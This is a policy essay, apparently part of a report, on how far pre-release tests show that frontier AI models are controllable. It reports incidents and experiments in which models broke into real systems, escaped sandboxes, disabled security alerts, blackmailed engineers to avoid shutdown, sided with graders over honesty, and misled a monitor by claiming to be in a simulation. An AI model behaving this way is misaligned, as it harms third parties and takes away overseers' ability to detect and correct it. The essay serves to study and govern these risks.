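*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes how the agents took over the computing cluster that ran their evaluation. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US testing centre who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

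Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari identifies Meta's model as Muse Spark and says that such cases exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls. Because the cases occurred at several developers, one company's training methods cannot fully explain them.

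### Whether a capability score would have predicted the incidents

Testers could have used a capability score to estimate how much damage a model might do, but not to predict which models would attack outsiders. UK AISI already knew that Mythos models could take over a weakly defended network, which was a good reason to restrict their internet access.

A low score could have been falsely reassuring, because the argument from weakness can fail even when the test result is correct. Opus 4.6 never completed UK AISI's simulated network takeover, but an early checkpoint of it gained administrator access to a real machine using a password it found in a file. The operators had already given it internet access, so it did not need to be able to break out of a sandbox.

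Anthropic later built two simulations to compare its models. In one, a hacking exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and researchers counted the runs in which the model took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In the other, the model could not finish an ordinary software task without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox.

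| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A model's ability doesn't determine its behaviour. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic considers the most capable of the eight models, never tried to escape its sandbox, while the much weaker Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs. But Mythos 5.1 committed severely harmful actions more often than most of the others, so a good result on one behavioural test doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

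Even two tests of much the same behaviour can give different results. In the weakened sandbox that Anthropic used for its November update, Mythos 5.1 tried to reach outside in 21% of scenarios, compared with 0% here. Each figure describes the model's behaviour in one set of scenarios. The rates in the table are also probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour.

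### When a model says it is only in a simulation

In every simulated hacking run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, it expressed a belief that some part of the scenario was fake. In 76% of those runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people were bots or actors. Since the environment was simulated, a developer could object that these runs are no evidence of how the model would act in the real world.

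The real incidents are strong evidence against this objection, because Mythos 5 wrote much the same thing while it was on the real internet. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage the mistake, since many training environments are simulations and a model may learn to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure.

UK AISI's follow-up makes the behaviour look worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers also repeatedly edited the summary of the model's earlier work to say that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, and the rate of attack did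 not fall. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from other developers.

Anthropic got a somewhat more reassuring result when it replayed the PyPI incident. When told unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published its package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do so. The two results come from different situations, and the timing of a warning may also matter. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the decision, but only 40% when given three turns earlier. Stating the rules only once, at the start of a 30-hour task, may therefore give an operator little protection.

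Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that behaves well only when it is sure its surroundings are real will be dangerous whenever it mistakes a real situation for a simulation.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal that Mythos 5 might behave this badly. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. No tester can cover every such combination, so the argument that good behaviour in tests shows a model is controllable depends on its training carrying over to new situations.

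Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how far it does. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average across three such tests. The researchers then trained it in different ways:

- About 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%.
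- Examples in which the assistant also gave good ethical reasons for resisting reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%.
- A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked about as well as that larger set.

Training on conversations about users' dilemmas improved the model's test result, although those conversations looked quite unlike the test, so the improvement had carried over to a different kind of situation. The model also did better on a broader audit. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score too, but it did not reduce bad behaviour on separate audits.

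The same score can be strong or weak evidence depending on how the developer trained the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios resembling the test, but in situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An official could not predict this difference from the blackmail score alone, and would need the training records or a test the developer had never seen.

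Perfect scores on this test did not rule out serious failures elsewhere. Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in the test up to 96% of the time, but by May 2026 every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score, according to an Anthropic summary quoted by skybrian in *Teaching Claude why*. Two months later, Mythos 5 attacked real people.

Some later evidence is more encouraging. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on a wider range of exercises, such as impossible tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. It graded how badly each version twisted the evidence in its favour, from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. Biased reasoning also fell in Anthropic's newest models before the company was tracking it closely, which suggests that training aimed at other problems had helped.

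Bad behavior learned in training can also carry over to other situations. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat for high scores. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models attacked.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The experiments are consistent with this. They show that good behaviour can carry over, sometimes a long way, but nobody can yet predict how far it will carry over in a particular model.

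Improvements are also hard to confirm afterwards. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better in replays of the July incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being evaluated. Only better training would give a government much reason to expect the same behaviour once the models are in use.

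### Reading a model's internals

Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, might one day settle such disagreements by showing whether a model had recognised a test or was hiding a plan. It has already helped to correct a misleading result from some of Anthropic's tests, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misalignment. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that the model had realised it was being tested.

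Such methods are increasingly needed because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's claims about a simulation led the program to classify the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the program flagged about 50%.

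Anthropic tried to find out whether Mythos 5 had really believed the internet was a simulation, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The model had explicitly called its environment simulated in connection with 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the tool's output sometimes includes made-up details, and Anthropic calls the finding only weakly suggestive. It still puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, though both have faults.

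Specialists disagree about how quickly the methods will improve. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving specific problems. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire was more hopeful. A preliminary study of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of its neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function.

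The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this work important but denies that it means researchers will soon solve interpretability, let alone alignment. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, an inspector would still need to know how the model uses the information, including in situations that have not arisen yet. For example, a neuron that represents deception might be active when a model deceives someone, but also when it reads a crime novel or decides not to lie.

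Verification also requires that independent inspectors get the same answer. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that, with earlier interpretability methods, different teams mapping the same model reported different results, and that attempts to use the maps for tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. For now, a government could reasonably use interpretability to challenge a suspiciously good test result, but not to certify that a model is under control.

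### What behavioural tests can still contribute

Behavioural tests can still expose bad behaviour and identify an unusually dangerous model. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed UK AISI's incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. It was also the worst of the eight models in the simulated hacking exercise.

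This agreement between simulation and reality is encouraging, but Anthropic designed the simulations after it knew what had gone wrong. To show that such tests can predict failures, a developer or government would have to publish its forecasts before a model goes into use and compare them with what happens.

In earlier tests, Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a simulated business and Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. Anthropic therefore knew about the kinds of behaviour involved, but it had not expected anything so severe.

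Using a model inside the company or after release can reveal behaviour that short tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, but saw the most concerning behaviour only during that wider use. The institute still considers testing before deployment necessary, but wants control to depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, so that a failure reaches fewer people and someone is ready to respond. This is sensible, provided the early users cannot suffer irreversible harm.

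Tests also help only if someone acts on them. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises in respecting limits and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose to release that version because its staff found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

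## Whether a result holds for the next version

Even a thorough test covers only one version of a model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI replaced their leading models every two to three months, so a finding that one version is controllable has little lasting use unless there is reason to think it also applies to the next.

### What can change after a test

A test result can go out of date without a new model, because customers and developers also change how they use the old one.

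| Change | Who can make it | What it can do to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Developer | Changes capability and propensity together, so neither result is safe to reuse |
| New scaffold | Developer or customer | Brings out ability that the test missed |
| New tools or permissions | Developer or customer | Lets the same mistake do more damage |
| More computation per answer | Developer or customer | Raises scores, possibly past a danger threshold |
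| User fine-tuning | Customer, or anyone if the weights are open | Can remove refusals or alter behaviour in unrelated areas |

Fine-tuning can affect more than the behaviour it targets. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly in general, for example by suggesting that a bored user try expired medicines. A company that fine-tunes a model for one narrow job could change its behaviour in areas that nobody would think to test again.

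If the weights stay the same, a new scaffold or a larger computing budget can only raise the upper limit of what a model can do, so an old capability score is, if anything, too low. The model's propensities can change in either direction. Findings about the developer's organisation probably stay valid longest. For example, if a drill shows that staff can restore the previous version within an hour, a change of weights does not invalidate that finding.

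### Testing at release, during training and in internal use

Most government testing, including the tests planned under Executive Order 14409, happens shortly before release, when the developer may already have been using the model for weeks. Tests during training can catch a problem earlier. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the company tracks signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Staff use these signs to decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. Unlike a single test at release, repeated measurements can also reveal a trend.

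Internal use shows how a model behaves on real work with real permissions. In one case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Such evidence is incomplete, because it depends on what the company's researchers are working on, and a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next.

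To compare versions more fairly, OpenAI has each model continue the same set of past conversations from the same point, with identifying details removed. This keeps the tasks constant, but a newer model may detect flaws in the simulation that an older one did not, and behave differently for that reason alone. OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores still help to rank models.

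Outsiders rarely see the training stage. OpenAI has given Apollo Research access to its largest RL run so far, but Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research complained in December that the evaluation covered only part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief replied that this misrepresented the planned access. Either way, a review of one run provides little evidence about the next unless the runs are alike in relevant ways.

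### How one model changed during its training

The clearest evidence of a propensity changing during training comes from OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) investigates whether the model was learning to do what people intended or what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want.

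The researchers separated them in these steps:

1. They took a checkpoint from o3's RL run and made two copies.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. They trained the other copy on documents saying the reverse.
4. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

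| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The second column of percentages should worry anyone who relies on honesty tests. When the model thought honesty would be rewarded, training appeared to make it more honest, with the rate of broken promises falling from 24% to 9%. When it thought finishing the task would be rewarded, the rate more than doubled over the same training. A government that gave both checkpoints an honesty test that the model could recognise could have concluded that the later one was safer.

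The same tendency appeared in 14 coding evaluations that used trivial preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Its choices changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

These checkpoints came from a run aimed at capability, without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that customers used. The effect may also be specific to some models or training methods. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developer published checkpoints from before and after this kind of RL.

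Training on flawed tasks seems to make the problem worse. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. Anthropic's experiment with a cheating variant of Claude Opus suggests that such a change can be easy to miss. Astral Codex Ten reports that the variant did no worse than the regular model on alignment tasks unrelated to hacking or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. Tests after further training should therefore include cases in which the model expects a reward for doing the wrong thing.

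### Why traits spread during training

A model can acquire a habit that nobody rewarded if the habit tends to occur in answers that earn rewards for other reasons. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations:

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

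Here *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is how strongly an answer shows it, and *ω* is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait become more likely. The last term averages any change in an answer's own trait score. For a trait visible in the text, such as flattery, this term is zero because the same words are equally flattering whichever checkpoint produced them.

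Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes each of these answers 10% more likely because they are correct more often than the others. The flattering share rises to 22%. If flattering answers keep the same relative advantage, their share reaches about 74% after 20 steps, even though the training did not reward flattery itself.

Selection can spread any trait that is present at all, even one too rare for a test to detect. If a trait doesn't appear in 1,000 test runs, its rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. With the same advantage as in the example, a trait at that rate would reach 50% in about 48 steps.

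Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model solving multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After only 100 training updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely matched the measured change.

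The equation explains a change after it has happened, because calculating *ω* requires the checkpoints from before and after the step. Forecasting the next version would also require knowing which traits future training will favour. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can also start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

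Training models on a wider range of situations is the usual advice, and it helped in Anthropic's experiment with Mythos 5, where a version trained on more kinds of exercise distorted the evidence less. But if the graders in all those exercises share a flaw, variety could also teach the model that pleasing graders works everywhere. Developers would have to check which effect is stronger in each training run.

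For now, evaluators can forecast capabilities better than propensities. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicted an overall performance rating from a model's release date, then used that rating to predict benchmark scores. Nobody has a comparable method for predicting whether a successor will deceive its operator. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do", and that the organisation now prioritises studying how training shapes behaviour.

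### When a new test is due

Since forecasts are weak, most rules try to specify when someone must test again. Developers' early safety frameworks based the timing on computing power and time elapsed. OpenAI's framework of 2023 called for new tests after a doubling of "effective" computing power, which also counts gains in efficiency. Google DeepMind's of May 2024 aimed for a test after every sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's of October 2024 set the threshold at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

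The companies have since revised these frameworks, but a trigger can quickly become too slow. Anthropic released versions 5.1 and 5.2 within six months of Mythos 5.

The EU's Code of Practice relies more on judgement. Developers who sign it set their own trigger points for lighter tests, such as a period of time, an amount of training computation or a new stage of development. They must also update their report to the AI Office if the case for calling a model's risks acceptable no longer holds, for instance after further training, new tools or more computation per answer. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the update before releasing the changed model. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

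These rules cover the right kinds of change, but they let the developer decide whether a change is large enough to matter, and the developer may not know until it has run the test.

A safety margin can cover some of the changes between tests. The Code requires one, which should allow for improvements in capability after the assessment. A developer would strengthen its safeguards while the model was still some way below the danger threshold. It could base the size of the margin on past progress. According to Epoch AI, the leading score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, tests six months apart would need a margin of at least 7 points, plus an allowance for measurement error. The 90% confidence interval for o3's score spans about 3 points, roughly what the leading score gains in eleven weeks. A margin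 based on capability does not cover changes in propensity.

A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a plan for future changes with its original application to the US Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what risks they could bring. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

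This works because a medical device has a defined use and a measurable standard. A program that looks for tumours in scans must find at least a certain share of the tumours, both before and after an update. Regulators could probably use such plans for some changes to general-purpose models, such as replacing a classifier with one that blocks at least as many attacks in an agreed test. A developer would probably find it much harder to write a plan for a successor model, because it may not be able to list the model's new abilities in advance.

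### Thirty days against the release calendar

The American order's 30-day maximum would have been between a third and a half of the time between major releases in 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about nine weeks after Mythos Preview, version 5.1 twelve weeks later, and version 5.2 after another two to three months. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* dates GPT-5.5 to April, GPT-5.6 to July and GPT-6 to early September, so the gaps were about three and two months.

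The government could therefore finish a 30-day test of one version before the next came out. If five developers each released a major model every 75 days and the government took the full 30 days for each test, it would be running two tests at once on average. A well-funded agency could manage that, but it would be a heavy workload for a centre with $10 million a year.

Development continues while a model is being tested. About a month after Mythos Preview launched, UK AISI had a newer checkpoint that could solve the "Cooling Tower" range, which the earlier one had failed. A month-long test of the older checkpoint could have been out of date by the time the testers wrote it up.

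### The risk over repeated releases

Small chances of error add up over many versions. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new versions are unsafe and that a test misses 30% of those. The chance that a version is unsafe and passes is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%. Over ten independent versions, the chance that at least one unsafe version passes is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. At one version every 75 days, ten versions take about two years. If five developers release ten each, the chance rises to about 78%.

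This calculation assumes that the developer permanently withholds any version that fails. In reality, the developer will probably retrain the model and test it again, which gives an unsafe model more chances to pass. The table below assumes that safe versions always pass and that each new test independently misses 30% of unsafe ones.

| What the developer does after a failure | Chance that a version is unsafe and released | Chance of at least one in ten versions |
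|---|---|---|
| Withholds the version | 3% | 26% |
| Retrains until it passes, with a 50% chance of fixing the fault each time | 4.6% | 38% |
| Retrains until it passes, without ever fixing the fault | 10% | 65% |

Retraining can do further harm if it teaches the model to behave well only in situations that look like the test. The test then misses more than 30% of unsafe versions, and its results become less trustworthy each time the developer uses it. A government that sees only the final passing result can't tell which row of the table applies. It would need to know how many times the model had failed and what the developer did in response. It should also keep a separate test that the developer has never used in training.

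The versions are also unlikely to be independent, since successors share data, methods and often weights, and testers often reuse the same test. If the same blind spot affects every version, the chance of at least one unsafe release is lower than 26%, but a single mistake could lead to a series of unsafe releases. The average number of unsafe releases stays at 0.3 in ten.

### Limiting each step in capability

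Another way to make old results more useful is to limit how far a new model may go beyond the last one that people knew how to oversee. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which calls for common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that these limits change as safety methods and human abilities improve. They want the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the models.

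The limits would rest mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower values meaning better prediction. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens before seeing each one. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is about 1.39. This average is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss when researchers measure it after pretraining. Undoing the logarithm gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

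Pachocki published figures for several OpenAI models. If they use natural logarithms, as is customary, they convert as follows:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average (geometric) probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

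Small differences in loss per token compound, so a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct text about 3 million times as probable over 100 tokens.

A developer can measure perplexity before it knows what the new model can do, and perplexity saturates more slowly than a benchmark. A shared limit would also make a developer less likely to fall behind because it was more cautious than its competitors. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

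A small drop in perplexity could still bring a large gain in ability. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear in the next range, and acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest achievable value, because some text is unpredictable. If that value were 0.60, for example, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Equal drops in perplexity could therefore bring increasingly large gains in ability.

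Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it leaves out RL. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from a Chinese technology news site, gives figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index:

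| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would not have triggered the limit, although Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi similarly notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart.

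Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more RL, where flawed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores or unintended goals. The o3 experiment suggests this concern is serious. Larger pretrained models, by contrast, have recently looked somewhat better behaved. Anthropic's automated misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, through 3.10 and 2.79 for two larger models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that these scores are becoming harder to interpret because models are increasingly aware of being tested.

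The remaining objection is that companies could manipulate the measure. For example, a developer close to the limit could train its model without the kind of text used in the measurement. The model would then be worse at predicting that text but almost as capable overall.

Outsiders could not easily detect this at present. OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that third parties cannot verify the figures. A government could ask every developer to run its models on the same secret collection of text and report the error per character rather than per token, since companies divide text into tokens differently. It would still have to check that they ran the right model. The milestone is even less settled. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied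 to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it.

Kaplan's objections are convincing against using perplexity as the sole limit, but both of OpenAI's documents call for using it alongside other measurements. A low perplexity could still be a good reason to require a new test, as long as a rise in capability after RL also required one.

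The same figures cast doubt on legal thresholds based on computing power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that lawmakers were assuming greater capability would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. If South Korea's law and the American FRONTIER bill count operations in the same way, most of those models would fall below their thresholds.

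Kaplan would instead combine capability benchmarks run after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research, and outside auditors working inside the company. Developers would also wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. The delay would give testers time to find faults before the model helped write the successor's code, design its training or check its safety.

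## How independent evaluators compare with state bodies

Outside auditors of the kind Kaplan proposes are already at work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team "employee-like access" to its systems in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators a month later. None of these evaluators has legal power over a developer. But they probably see more of how a developer trains and monitors its models than government testers do, and they spend more of their time examining whether a model might work against its developer.

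### What METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI do

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, now assesses whole companies as well as measuring what their models can do unaided. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR examined the agents the companies used internally and judged the risk of a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run inside a company without its permission. In June, METR (2026) argued for assessing companies at regular intervals instead of testing one model at a time, because such assessments do not depend on any one release and can cover internal models that customers never see.

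Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work. Developers do give it model access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Apollo Research specialises in scheming, and worked with OpenAI on the study of reward-seeking in o3. Under its November agreement, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the plan, which has Apollo assess four claims:

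- Training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer's control.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not tried it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

If all four claims held up, they would provide much more evidence about control than a capability score. The claim about detection may be the hardest to support, because newer models' reasoning is harder to monitor.

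Epoch AI mostly works from outside the AI companies. It builds benchmarks, tracks trends and combines published scores into its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI and METR created MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing the source code. Current agents can finish MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made early grants to both Epoch AI and Apollo.

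### Who controls what they publish

METR's access to Anthropic has grown over about a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company supplied drafts and internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

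A developer that cannot veto an evaluator's conclusions can still keep the supporting evidence from being published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out of a separate project in which Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR was free to give its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe what was missing.

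Apollo has similar terms at OpenAI. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September.

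Under such terms, METR or Apollo can verify a claim, and everyone else has to trust their verdict. That is better than trusting the developer, but a government that relied on their verdict without seeing the evidence would not have verified the claim.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports this with eight claims, which mainly concern Mythos 5 and a system called "Model 2":

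1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will cause little harm in expectation.
3. Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and has escaped notice is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts will cause little harm in expectation.
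5. If known or context-dependent misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, Anthropic's defences would be likely to limit the harm.
6. They would be somewhat likely to do so for unknown, pervasive misalignment.
7. Anthropic has thought through the threats well enough.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately built misalignment into a model is low.

Claim 6 is noticeably weaker than claim 5. If a model were misaligned throughout and hid it, Anthropic could not count on stopping it. The argument therefore depends heavily on such models being very unlikely or not very good at acting covertly.

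Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking hidden, pervasive misalignment very unlikely: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. By its own account, each reason alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if no single problem would undermine all four. Evaluation awareness, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument, could undermine at least two of them, the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models.

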